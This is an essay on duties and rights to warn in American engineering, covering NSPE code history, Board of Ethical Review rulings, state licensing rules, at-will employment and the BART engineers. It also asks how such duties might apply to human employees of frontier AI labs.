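# Duties to warn in engineering and medicine, and whether they fit frontier AI labs

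## What a duty to warn is, and how it differs from a right to warn

A person with a duty to warn must report a danger to someone who can act on it, and faces blame or a penalty for staying silent. Codes of conduct in engineering and medicine contain such duties, some of which apply even when an employer or client objects. A right to warn is weaker because it protects people from punishment for reporting a danger but does not require them to report it. Employees of frontier AI companies asked for such a right in a 2024 open letter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers.

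Suppose an engineer at a parts manufacturer tests a weld, finds that it will not hold, and tells the manager, who orders the part shipped anyway. One could claim that the engineer may warn somebody else, meaning that it would not be wrong to do so. One could also claim that the engineer must warn somebody else, so that silence would be a failing, or that the law forbids the company to punish the engineer for warning. People tend to confuse these claims, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

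### Permission, duty and protection

Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* reproduces the philosopher Richard De George's criteria for when engineers in large corporations may go public about an unsafe product and when they must. They are morally permitted to go public if the harm would be serious, they have told their superiors, and they have then exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors. They are obligated to do so only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that going public would prevent the harm.

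If the board also refuses to stop the shipment, the weld engineer may go to a newspaper. They have a duty to go only if they hold test records that would convince an outsider and a news story would probably stop the part before it fails. Awkwardly, these demanding conditions mean that engineers have less of a duty to expose a company that keeps few records or has a reputation for ignoring criticism.

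Legal duties can be stricter. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Standards of Professional Conduct* require every licensed engineer in the state to notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when a manager overrules the engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger the public. This duty applies even if the engineer lacks the documented evidence or good odds of success that De George requires. Another clause combines a duty with a permission. Licensees who have reason to believe that someone has broken the laws on engineering practice "shall report it to the Division", the state regulator, and "may report it to appropriate legal authorities". The standards do not prohibit employers from firing engineers who comply.

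That protection comes from a separate law, the Illinois Whistleblower Act. Its section *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, in the Illinois Compiled Statutes, covers employees who believe in good faith that a company practice is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Their employer may not retaliate if they tell a supervisor, an officer, a board member or a government agency. The section applies to employees with or without a professional licence, and it does not require anyone to report.

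The weld engineer may well have this protection but no duty to warn. The Illinois Compiled Statutes exempt employees of manufacturing businesses from the engineering licensing law for work they do in making and selling the company's products. An engineer in such a factory can therefore work without a licence, and one who does breaks no licensing rule by keeping quiet.

The law can also protect a warning that is not morally permissible. De George was writing about going public, but if his conditions also applied to reports to a government agency, an engineer who called the agency before telling the manager would have skipped two of the three conditions for permission. Illinois law would still protect that engineer. In a state with no such statute, an unlicensed engineer who had taken the concern all the way up to the board would have De George's permission to speak but possibly no legal protection.

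### Five questions

Rules about warning vary a good deal from one profession to the next, and five questions bring out most of the variation:

1. What danger triggers the duty?
2. Whom must the person tell?
3. Who punishes silence?
4. Who protects the person who speaks?
5. What happens to confidential information?

For a licensed engineer in Illinois, the duty to warn and the legal protection for warning do not fully match. The duty applies when the public's "health, safety, or welfare" is in danger. The Whistleblower Act more narrowly protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, although the engineer needs only a good-faith belief that the danger is real. An engineer could therefore be obliged to report a vague but worrying problem and have weaker protection for doing so. The conduct standards also leave the engineer to work out which "other authority" is appropriate, whereas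 the Act lists the recipients it covers, which do not include journalists.

Under *Grounds for disciplinary action*, in the Illinois Compiled Statutes, a state department can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks the rules, including by failing to give a required warning, or impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed engineers may not reveal facts they learned in a professional capacity without consent, "except as authorized or required" by the licensing law and its rules. This exception allows them to give the warnings that the rules require.

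### Codes, licences and licensing boards

A professional code is a written set of conduct rules that a profession adopts for its members. The best-known example in American engineering is the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Its first canon requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Its fourth requires them to act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees". These two duties conflict for the weld engineer, and the word "paramount" means that the duty to the public comes first.

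A society's code has limited force on its own. NSPE cannot stop anyone from practising, because the states license engineers. A licence is a state's permission to practise a profession, and a licensing board is the public body that grants it and can suspend or withdraw it. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* (Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, 2011) traces the system to a run of fatal construction failures in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, and the other states took about forty years to follow. An applicant typically has to earn an accredited engineering degree, gain four years of increasingly difficult experience and pass two examinations. The licence confers some exclusive powers. According to *Licensure*, a page from NCEES, the national council of the licensing boards, only a licensed engineer can sign,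 seal and submit engineering drawings.

The governor usually appoints the board, which is made up mostly of engineers and includes one or more members of the public. Staff of the board or of the state attorney general investigate each complaint with one board member. The board then decides whether the complaint has merit and what discipline to impose. The engineer has a right to a hearing and can appeal, eventually to the courts. Boards share the results of their cases, so an engineer who loses a licence in one state may be unable to get or keep one in another.

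A code becomes enforceable when a state writes its rules into law, as Illinois has done with wording close to NSPE's. Even then, it applies only to licensed engineers. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets engineers employed by companies work without a licence. Musselman and colleagues counted fourteen states that had no such exemption in 2011. In the other states, many of the people who design and test manufactured products have little reason to fear losing a licence.

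### At-will employment

Protection matters more in the United States than in most countries because American employers can dismiss people easily. According to an undated overview by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), every state except Montana presumes employment to be "at-will", meaning the employer can end it at any time, for any legal reason or none. The employer can also cut pay, hours or benefits without notice. In California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, the Labor Code (2024) lets either party end a job that has no specified term "on notice to the other". Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), an employer needs good cause to dismiss someone who has completed probation, and may not dismiss anyone for reporting a violation of public policy.

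Elsewhere the weld engineer has to find an exception. Courts in many states allow a claim when a dismissal offends public policy, but NCSL reports that most of them look for that policy only in the state's constitution and statutes. A minority also accept administrative rules or professional codes of ethics. Where courts don't accept administrative rules, an engineer could be fired for reporting a weld that a regulation required them to report, and still have no claim of this kind. A company handbook that promises not to punish people for raising concerns may create an implied contract, but these are difficult to prove and an employer can usually defeat them with a clear disclaimer. NCSL counted about seventeen states with a general whistleblower statute covering private employees, though that count is old and the number may have changed. Workers in the remaining states had to look for protection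 in laws on particular subjects, such as workplace safety or accounting fraud.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of them, a range that reflects cases with missing information. Between 20 and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and 43 to 57% suffered some harm to their careers. These figures do not measure the risk to an ordinary employee, because the sample is small and consists of famous cases in which the report got through, and a dramatic firing helps make a case famous. The sample also leaves out people who saw a danger and said nothing, who are the people a duty to warn is meant to persuade to speak.

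### Whistleblowing, confidentiality and nondisparagement

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger in one's own organisation. It is internal when the report goes to someone inside with the power to act, such as a senior manager or the board, and external when it goes to a regulator, a legislator or the public. Some writers reserve the word for external reports. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* calls the internal kind "internal reporting". It says that when an organisation punishes or discourages people who speak up internally, the bad practice tends to get worse until someone goes to the press or a government agency.

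The cases that Beri and Baker collected fit that account. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. The same person therefore often warns internally at one stage and externally at another, and a rule that covers only one stage may not help that person at the other. If an engineer's only duty is to tell the manager about the weld, the engineer has already met it when the manager says to ship the part.

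Contracts can block the external route in two ways that are easy to confuse. A confidentiality agreement forbids revealing a company's non-public information, while a nondisparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is true or based on public information. The weld engineer would breach a confidentiality agreement by sending the test results to a newspaper. If the engineer left the company, read about a recall in the newspaper and wrote online that the firm had always been careless about safety, that would reveal no secret but would still breach a nondisparagement clause.

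Professional rules treat confidentiality and criticism of an employer very differently. Both the NSPE code and the Illinois Administrative Code require engineers to keep an employer's information confidential, except when the law or the rules themselves authorise or require disclosure. Neither forbids criticising an employer. The closest rule in each forbids maliciously or falsely injuring other engineers' reputations, and Illinois also forbids criticising their work "indiscriminately". Confidentiality has an obvious purpose in engineering, since clients have to share designs with the people they hire, but the professional purpose of a promise never to criticise is harder to see.

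### Frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its staff may see dangers that outsiders cannot, because they can work with a model before its release, read the results of safety tests, and know how well the company guards the model against theft and whether it followed its own safety policy. Companies have to publish little of this. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored, on average, 47% for openness about their models' risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this opacity, and the trade secrecy and copyright law that can block disclosure, as reasons to look to whistleblowers. But Bommasani and colleagues also argue that developers alone cannot fully understand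 the risks of their models, and that outside testers, who are more numerous and more varied, find problems that company teams miss.

Dangers that lab staff see may also be harder to report than a bad weld, which an engineer can test again in front of a sceptic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that the nature and timing of the risks from powerful AI may be extremely hard to determine in advance and that experts disagree about them, so an employee could struggle to show the "substantial and specific danger" that legal protection often requires. It describes one proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Staff cannot always point to a broken law instead. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that a lab that released a model without following its own safety policy might be taking a clear risk without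 doing anything illegal.

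## The engineer's duty to report danger: the code and its rulings

American engineers did not always have a duty to warn the public. According to *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), every major American engineering society had a code of ethics by 1915, but those codes mostly covered how members should treat their clients and each other. The code that members of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) approved in September 1914, reprinted in Hoke (2014), had six articles. They required members to act for clients as "a faithful agent or trustee" and forbade them, among other things, to undercut a rival's fees, take over another engineer's job or advertise in "self-laudatory language". None concerned the public. Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, writes that the engineers who adopted the code cared about public welfare but thought it so basic to engineering that they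 didn't need to write it down.

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's "first professional obligation". Engineers had to try to remedy dangerous defects, but the only people the code required them to tell were the client or employer. Members who found they had joined an enterprise "of questionable character" were supposed to leave it and to keep technical criticism out of the general press. Under these rules, the weld engineer from the previous section would have done enough by telling the manager.

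Hoke uses an invented case to show how far the profession has moved since 1914. A company hires an engineer to check how it disposes of manufacturing waste, and the engineer finds that the disposal is illegal. The company accepts the report, reminds the engineer of the confidentiality agreement and seems unlikely to fix anything. Hoke thinks that an engineer who kept quiet might have satisfied the 1914 code but would violate ASCE's 2014 code. The "faithful agent" clause is almost the same in both codes, but a duty to the public now outranks it.

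### How "paramount" reached the first line

In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to enrol engineers of every kind, adopted principles that made the duty to public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". The word "paramount" took a long time to become common in engineering codes. Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that none of the early attempts to improve on the first codes achieved much.

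In 1947, all eight major engineering organisations adopted or assented to a set of Canons of Ethics. A committee under the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, which coordinated the technical societies, had drafted them. NSPE also adopted the Canons, and one of its early rulings quotes them. Under the Canons, engineers had to have "due regard" for life and health, which is weaker than holding them "paramount". They had to guard against dangerous conditions in their own work and alert whoever was responsible for dangerous conditions elsewhere. If a non-technical manager overruled them, they had to explain the likely consequences, but they did not have to tell anyone outside the organisation.

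In 1957 NSPE added Rules of Professional Conduct to the Canons, and in 1964 it replaced both with a single code (NSPE, 2026). One of the 1957 rules already called the duty to public welfare "paramount". Another required engineers to alert the building authorities and withdraw if a client insisted on unsafe plans. The code of the mid-1970s went further and required engineers to notify "the proper authority" of any condition they observed that endangered public safety or health. But its section on the public still opened with "proper regard", and "paramount" appeared in a subsection. By the late 1980s the duty to hold public safety paramount had become the first canon, and it still is.

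### The overruled-judgment rule

NSPE's current code, last revised in 2019, requires engineers whose judgment "is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

This trigger is narrower than the 1970s rule, under which observing a danger was enough, and narrower than the late 1980s wording, which covered the public's "safety, health, property or welfare". NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* lists amendments from 1935 to 2019 but omits the change that narrowed this wording. The Illinois licensing rules still cover welfare, so a licensed engineer there might have to give a warning that NSPE's rule doesn't require.

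Under other clauses, engineers who know of an alleged violation of the code must report it to professional bodies and, "when relevant", to public authorities. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, engineers must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

The rule is vaguer about who should receive the warning. Schwartz (2017), writing as NSPE's general counsel in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, concedes that the term "appropriate authorities" does not make clear which agency engineers should call. Schwartz adds that an engineer who has reported to the right authority has generally done enough, even if the authority does nothing.

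The code also has two rules on confidentiality. The one described above allows disclosure when the law or the code authorises or requires it. The other covers confidential information about a client's or employer's business or technical processes, and has no exceptions. Read alone, this rule would prohibit the weld engineer from showing the test results to a regulator.

NSPE has a Board of Ethical Review to settle such questions. The society's president appoints the board's seven members from among its licensed members. Since 1954, the board has published opinions on short, anonymous cases. The first two digits of a case number give the year.

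### Danger outranks confidentiality

One of the Board's early cases closely resembles the weld engineer's. A company is building an automated mass transit system, and the assembly fails its final tests. The engineer in charge of the department reports the failure, and superiors reply that the company will meet its contract by shipping the equipment anyway, without telling the client. The engineer objects, but the company ships the equipment. NSPE publishes the ruling without a number or year, but the rules it cites place it between 1957 and 1964.

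The Board held that the engineer had to do more than object, and that the duty of confidentiality was "subordinate in these circumstances" to public safety. The engineer should first exhaust every appeal inside the company, then tell the company about the plan to go outside it, and then inform the client and the responsible authorities. De George also requires engineers to exhaust internal appeals before going public. Unlike the Board, De George requires strong evidence that the warning would work before there is a duty to give it.

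In NSPE's *Knowledge of Information Damaging to Client's Interest* (1976), Case 76-4, a corporation needs a permit to discharge waste into a body of water. Its consultant finds that the discharge will violate state standards and tells the corporation so verbally. The corporation ends the contract, pays the consultant in full and asks the consultant not to write a report. It then presents data at a public hearing to show that it meets the standards. The Board ruled that the consultant had to report the findings to the state authority. It held that the confidentiality rule did not prevent this because the findings did not disclose the client's business affairs or technical processes. That seems a generous reading of the rule, given that the client had paid for the findings.

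The Board addressed the problem more directly in NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations* (1989), Case 89-7. The owner of a 60-year-old apartment building hires an engineer to check its structure before a sale, and they agree that the report will stay confidential. The engineer finds the structure sound, but the owner mentions that the electrical and mechanical systems violate building codes and won't be repaired before the sale. The engineer has no expertise in either system but realizes that the defects could injure the tenants. The engineer warns the owner and briefly mentions the conversation in the report, but tells nobody else.

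This time the Board admitted that the information was confidential and that the stricter of the two confidentiality rules made no exception for danger. But it reasoned that no section of the code should be read alone. The other confidentiality rule allows any disclosure that the code requires, the overruled-judgment rule requires engineers to notify the appropriate authority, and the word "paramount" gives safety priority. The Board therefore found the engineer's silence unethical. The decision stretches the overruled-judgment rule somewhat, since the engineer's job was to assess the structure and the owner had not rejected any finding about it. Under this decision, an engineer can have a duty to warn about a danger outside their specialty, even if they learned about it only because a client confided in them.

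In Case 90-5, NSPE's *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (1990), tenants sue their landlord over defects that make their building less pleasant to live in. The landlord's attorney hires an engineer as an expert witness, and the engineer finds serious structural defects, not mentioned in the lawsuit, that pose an immediate threat to the tenants. The attorney says the findings must stay confidential because they are part of the case, and the engineer complies.

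The Board held that the engineer should have told the public authorities and the tenants. It relied again on the exception for disclosures that the code requires, and said that state licensing rules might also require disclosure. It did not examine whether a court would have enforced the attorney's instruction. An engineer who followed the ruling could therefore comply with the code and still have a legal dispute with the client.

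### Danger and other wrongs

The Board has demanded much less of engineers when misconduct does not threaten anyone's safety. The standard example is Case 82-5, NSPE's *Whistleblowing* (1982). An engineer at a large defence company reviews subcontractors' work, decides that one subcontractor's plans will cause excessive cost and delay, and urges management to reject them. Management refuses. After more memos, it puts a critical note in the engineer's file and imposes three months' probation, after which the engineer will be dismissed if their performance has not improved.

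The engineer asked the NSPE Board whether engineers had a duty to continue such a campaign. The Board answered that the engineer had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience", but no obligation to continue or to report the matter outside. The Board contrasted this with two cases from the 1960s. In Case 61-10, engineers objected to the redesign of a commercial product that posed no safety problem, and the Board left the decision to management. In Case 65-12, engineers believed that a product was unsafe, and the Board held that they could refuse to work on it, even though they would probably lose their jobs.

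Six years later the Board used the same distinction against an engineer who had tried fairly hard to warn city officials. In NSPE's *City Engineer* (1988), Case 88-6, food-processing plants send large amounts of vegetable waste into a city's sewers during a canning season that overlaps with the rainy season. The city engineer warns the city administrator that the disposal plant cannot handle the load, and also speaks privately to members of the city council. The administrator orders the engineer not to discuss the problem with anyone else, gives control of the sewage system to a technician and threatens to fire the engineer. Heavy storms arrive, and the waste ponds must either release their contents into the river or overflow into it. State law requires the city to report this condition to the state water pollution authority.

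The engineer had warned superiors repeatedly, against orders and at some personal risk, but the Board still found a breach. Because the case involved danger to the public, the engineer had "an ethical obligation" as well as "an ethical right" to report it. Council members who had shown they would not act were not the proper authorities, so the engineer should have gone to state officials. The Board could not say exactly when this duty arose, but suggested that it did so once the engineer was reasonably certain the city would do nothing and judged that a danger was probable.

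In practice, an engineer must accept a poor commercial decision, may report wasted public money, and must report a danger to public health or safety. This is a workable distinction, but the Board's reasons for it are not entirely consistent. In Case 82-5, the Board treated the complaint as within the code because the code protects public "welfare" and heavy public spending affects welfare. It then said that engineers have to report when circumstances endanger the public's "health, safety, and welfare". If wasted money harms welfare, reporting it would seem to be a duty too, and the Board did not explain why it was only a right.

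Damage to property also gets less protection than the current rule suggests. In a ruling from about 2021, NSPE considered an engineer who was designing a retaining wall for a homeowner and noticed that a builder had run sprinkler pipes through an unheated garage. Frozen pipes could flood the house or disable the sprinklers. The Board held that the engineer had to tell the owner but did not have to investigate or propose a repair. It contrasted the pipes with sparking wires or a water heater leaking carbon monoxide, where the danger to life would be clear. The owner had not refused to act, so the Board did not decide what the engineer would have to do if the owner ignored the warning.

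### How sure, how soon and how far

The duty to report also depends on the strength of the engineer's evidence. In Case 97-13, a police officer lost control of a patrol car on a bridge and died when the wall gave way. An engineer assigned only to inspect the pavement later noticed what looked like an old defect in the wall and told the client, which told the public agency responsible for the bridge. The client then asked the engineer to leave the observation out of the final report, and the engineer agreed. The Board approved because the inspection had been only visual and the engineer had no evident expertise in structures, but it required the engineer to keep the notes and check that the agency followed up. The Board might well have ruled differently if the engineer had tested the wall carefully. In Case 17-3, an engineer examining a beam after a fire calculated that it had always been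 seriously undersized. Other houses in the development might share the design, and the Board required a warning to their owners, the community association and building officials.

Case 13-11, NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, makes the duty to report depend on the engineer's own judgment of the risk. A fire protection engineer writing a confidential report finds that residents of some apartments cannot hear the fire alarm. The owner loses financing for a renovation, which delays the repair. The Board held that an engineer who considers the risk "imminent and ongoing" must press the owner to protect the residents and go to code enforcement officials if the owner does not. It added that it considered this risk imminent and ongoing.

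Engineers are also expected to follow up on less immediate dangers. In one case, an engineer investigating a fire found that a building's roof was sagging and its walls were leaning, though it was not about to collapse. The engineer warned the client and phoned the county building official, who never called back. NSPE held that the engineer had to try again in writing with the official's supervisor, the fire marshal or another agency. This duty goes further than Schwartz's summary suggests, unless an unreturned phone call does not count as a report.

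In that ruling the Board also compared two of its older cases. In Case 00-5, a local government engineer closes a bridge with rotten supports. A public works director who is not an engineer has it patched and reopened with a five-ton limit, and log trucks and tankers then cross it regularly. The Board called for a "full-bore" campaign directed at the engineer's supervisor, county prosecutors, state and federal highway officials and the state licensing board. In Case 07-10, an engineer learns that the new owner of a barn the engineer designed has removed some of the columns holding up the roof. Written warnings to the owner and the town supervisor were enough, provided the engineer followed up. The bridge put more people in more immediate danger, and the engineer was responsible for the bridge.

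The Board has applied the same approach to software. A young engineer at a hospital learns that colleagues may cut back on testing a system that connects commercial software to patient monitors in intensive care. The engineer argues against it and gets the impression that speaking up has damaged their prospects there. According to NSPE, the engineer should keep raising the concern, up to the body that runs the hospital, and if that fails, "may be required" to report to an outside authority. The hedge is understandable because it is unclear from the case which tests the group would drop or whether patients would be harmed.

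### When the employer fires the engineer first

In NSPE's Case 18-5, *Public Health and Safety*, a boiler manufacturer changes to a cheaper foreign supplier. The manufacturer's quality control engineer tests the new valves and switches, finds them inferior and possibly unsafe, and rejects the first shipment. A supervisor overrules the engineer. When the engineer goes to senior management, the supervisor fires the engineer for insubordination. The engineer then contacts a federal agency.

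NSPE's Board found the report to the agency justified because the engineer had first gone to the supervisor and then to higher management in good faith. It also found that the supervisor acted unethically by firing the engineer. It could make that second finding because the supervisor was also a professional engineer. The code covers only individual engineers, so a manager who wasn't one would not have violated it by doing the same thing.

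In Cases 65-12, 82-5 and 88-6, the Board acknowledged that engineers who object may well lose their jobs, which its rulings cannot restore. In Case 88-6, it held that the risk of losing their jobs did not excuse engineers from reporting a danger.

### Who punishes silence

The Board's opinions are advisory. NSPE describes them as educational, not as judgments on the ethics of specific people. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* adds that they are not legal advice, and that NSPE keeps opinions from before 1980 only for historical purposes, since they may no longer be valid. That caution applies to the transit system and water pollution cases, although the Board cited the pollution case again around 2021 and said that its concepts still held.

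Engineering societies can reprimand, suspend or expel their members, according to Schwartz, who notes that members who wrongly reveal confidential information also risk a reprimand. Luegenbiehl and Davis thought in 1992 that a society was unlikely to expel or even formally censure an engineer for breaking its code. The main consequence would be the bad opinion of people who knew what the engineer had done.

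State licensing boards have more power, and in some states, including Illinois, the rules they enforce include the duty to warn. In Texas, engineers must first notify the parties involved of any engineering decision or practice that might endanger the public (*22 Tex. Admin. Code § 137.55*). If they judge that a risk remains unresolved, they must report any misconduct, incompetence or illegal conduct to the board or to civil or criminal authorities. This answers part of Schwartz's complaint about vagueness, because a Texas engineer can always go to the licensing board. Enforcement and penalties vary by state (NSPE, 2018).

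Nobody seems to have published a national count of how often boards punish engineers for failing to warn, but individual boards' published records suggest it is rare. *The Standard* (2026), published by the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, reports five disciplinary cases in its April issue. They concern a defective land survey, an unlicensed person offering surveying services, a firm working without the required certificate, an engineer whom other states had already disciplined, and an engineer fined $500 for failing to disclose their own West Virginia penalty on a renewal form.

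Maryland's cases look similar. Recent entries in the Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* include fines of $300 to $1,500 for neglecting continuing education or sealing drawings with a lapsed licence. The 2017 entries include more continuing-education fines and one licence suspension for gross negligence.

These are only a few cases from two states, and one-line summaries can leave out a lot. A board might punish a failure to warn under a different charge. *What are the Most Common Ethics Violations for Professional Engineers*, a guide from PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, includes conscious indifference to public safety, which can be a failure to act. Still, a board can easily prove missed courses and lapsed licences from its own files. To punish a failure to warn, it must first learn about a danger that the engineer and the employer both kept quiet about,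 probably after an accident or a colleague's complaint.

### Engineers without a licence

Luegenbiehl and Davis wrote in 1992 that most American engineers were not licensed, though they gave no percentage. The current share working under the industrial exemption is hard to establish because these engineers appear on no board's register. Counting licences does not help much either, because many engineers hold several. Alabama issued 720 professional engineer licences in the first half of its 2025–26 financial year, 605 of them on the basis of a licence from another jurisdiction.

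The exemption matters most for engineers on the staff of industrial companies, like those in the Board's cases about the transit system, the defence equipment and the boilers. The engineer and the supervisor in the boiler case were both licensed, but in a state with a broad industrial exemption they might not have needed to be. A licensing board would then have had no licence to revoke if the engineer kept quiet about the valves or the supervisor fired someone for speaking up.

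## Engineers who warned: BART in 1972 and Challenger in 1986

NSPE's rulings concern anonymous engineers, and readers rarely learn what became of them. The outcomes are known in two famous American cases. In 1972 the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had taken their doubts about its train control to a member of its board of directors. In 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger in cold weather, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

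### Three engineers at BART

The Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART) was a public body with a twelve-member board. It planned to run trains at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control and hired a consortium of three engineering firms to manage construction. Westinghouse won the train control contract in 1967. Roberts writes in *BART History* that its bid of about $26 million was $3 million below the next one, and that BART could not legally have chosen a higher bidder.

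The fullest account of what followed is *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* by Stephen Unger, an engineer who sided with the three and worked from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group developing the train control. He believed that neither BART nor the consortium was set up to supervise that work, and said so in five memos, the first in April 1969. In one report he predicted that failures in the finished system would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang, wrote similar memos and got vague answers and a warning not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, complained about how BART and the consortium were supervising the installation and testing, and his managers did not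 act either.

In late 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of the board. Helix gave a report to the other directors and senior management, then told the press, which went further than the engineers wanted. Hjortsvang told the journalist Gordon Friedlander that approaching Helix was a last attempt to get management's attention, and that going public was the worst thing Helix could do. At a public meeting in late February 1972, a consulting engineer presented the criticisms, and the consortium and Westinghouse defended their work. The board voted ten to two to back management.

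Management then identified the three engineers and told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART dismissed them in early March without giving written reasons. Blankenzee later alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him.

Bruder had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers just before the board meeting. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and sent a critical report to the state senate in June. The legislature's own study found several instances of mismanagement but did not mention the engineers.

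BART began passenger service on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later, on 2 October, a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran through a sand barrier at the end of the track. Friedlander (1975), in *Fixing BART*, traced the accident to a crystal oscillator that transmitted the wrong speed command. Unger's encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, instead attributes it to a short circuit in a transistor, which made the train speed up when it should have slowed down. Unger reports several injuries, Roberts mentions a few bruised passengers, and BART's own chronology records no injuries.

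Unger treats the overrun as dramatic confirmation of the engineers' concerns. The overrun showed that the train control could fail dangerously, but nothing in Unger's account suggests that the engineers had predicted this fault. The later reviews are better evidence for their general complaint. A panel of three engineers appointed by the state senate found the train control substandard, and several other independent studies also broadly supported the three BART engineers.

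### Did they have to warn?

The three engineers had met the first part of NSPE's overruled-judgment rule, which is to notify the employer, by repeatedly telling their managers. Whether they had to go further depends on how much of their complaint was about safety. A train that stops every few hours is mainly a nuisance, and poor supervision and unrealistic opening dates resemble the cost and delay in NSPE's Case 82-5, which the defence engineer had a right but no duty to report. But a train control system that nobody is supervising properly could also cause a collision, and the case for a duty rests on that risk.

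They seem to have chosen a reasonable person to tell. Under NSPE's early transit ruling, engineers had to exhaust every internal appeal before going outside the company, and a director is about as high as an internal appeal can go. Their conduct afterwards was weaker. Unger wrote in 1973 that they had done nothing that could reasonably be called improper, but a later postscript acknowledges that they had falsely denied to management that they were behind Helix's intervention.

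After the board voted, the engineers could still have gone to the state. BART needed state approval to run trains through its tunnel under the bay, and the California Public Utilities Commission was pressing for wider safety margins. BART fired the engineers about a week after the vote, and their professional society took the matter to the legislature.

In November 1972 some of the society's officers, including the president who had taken Bruder's call, charged the local chapter that had investigated BART with unethical conduct. They cited a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter, but the society then dropped out of the dispute, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the consortium's firms. Roy Anderson, who had helped to lead the society's investigation, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* (1974)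 whether engineering societies could protect engineers who followed their ethics, and concluded that they "probably" could not.

### The brief and the settlement

The three engineers sued BART for $885,000, claiming breach of contract and violation of their constitutional rights. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets an outsider advise the court. The IEEE took no position on the facts.

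IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute* reproduces the two rulings that IEEE's lawyers wanted from the court. The first would admit professional ethics as evidence. The second would hold that every engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract.

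This was an ingenious way around at-will employment because it turned the profession's rules into a contract term that engineers could enforce. The duty to warn would itself have protected engineers who warned, whereas Illinois has one law for the duty and another for the protection. The three engineers would still have had to convince a court that BART fired them for protecting the public rather than for something else, such as lying to their managers.

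No court ruled on the argument. Shortly after IEEE filed the brief, BART offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000, and the engineers took it. Unger says they were short of money and unsure of winning, partly because of the false denial. IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics* credits the brief with bringing about the settlement, which the timing makes plausible but does not prove. By then BART was making similar complaints itself, having sued Westinghouse, the consortium and other suppliers in November 1974 for more than $200 million, alleging faulty design and manufacture.

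Lawyers used the brief's reasoning in later cases, according to Unger's encyclopedia entry. Some courts let engineers sue for a civil wrong as well as for breach of contract, which made punitive damages possible. The three engineers took one to two years to re-establish their careers. They said afterwards that they could not have justified doing anything else.

### What became of IEEE's support

In 1978 IEEE's committee on the social implications of technology gave the three BART engineers its first award for outstanding service in the public interest and $750 each. IEEE also set up a Member Conduct Committee that year. Some directors wanted the new committee only to discipline members who broke the code of ethics, but under a compromise it could also support members whose jobs were at risk because they had followed the code.

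The first person it supported was Virginia Edgerton, who lost her job after writing a memo warning that a new computer program might slow New York's police emergency dispatch. Another was Salvador Castro, whose employer refused to fix a design defect in an infant incubator and fired him. Castro reached the committee through IEEE's ethics hotline, where volunteers advised engineers in their own specialties. One volunteer, a medical engineer, met Castro and judged the request had merit, and IEEE's directors agreed to intervene if the case reached court. In both cases, as at BART, IEEE helped after the dismissal.

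The hotline opened in 1996 and lasted about two years. Unger, who chaired the ethics committee at the time, says in a statement reproduced by IEEE that the institute's executive committee closed the hotline without hearing the ethics committee's case, then rejected its own task force's advice to reopen it. In 1998 a former IEEE president argued that the institute should stay out of ethical disputes between employers and employees. According to IEEE Spectrum, a sentence added to the conduct committee's manual in 2005 made this a formal restriction. Walter Elden, a former committee member, argues in ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism* that the restriction contradicts IEEE's bylaws, which let members request support against employers. Elden blames the change on leaders sympathetic to business.

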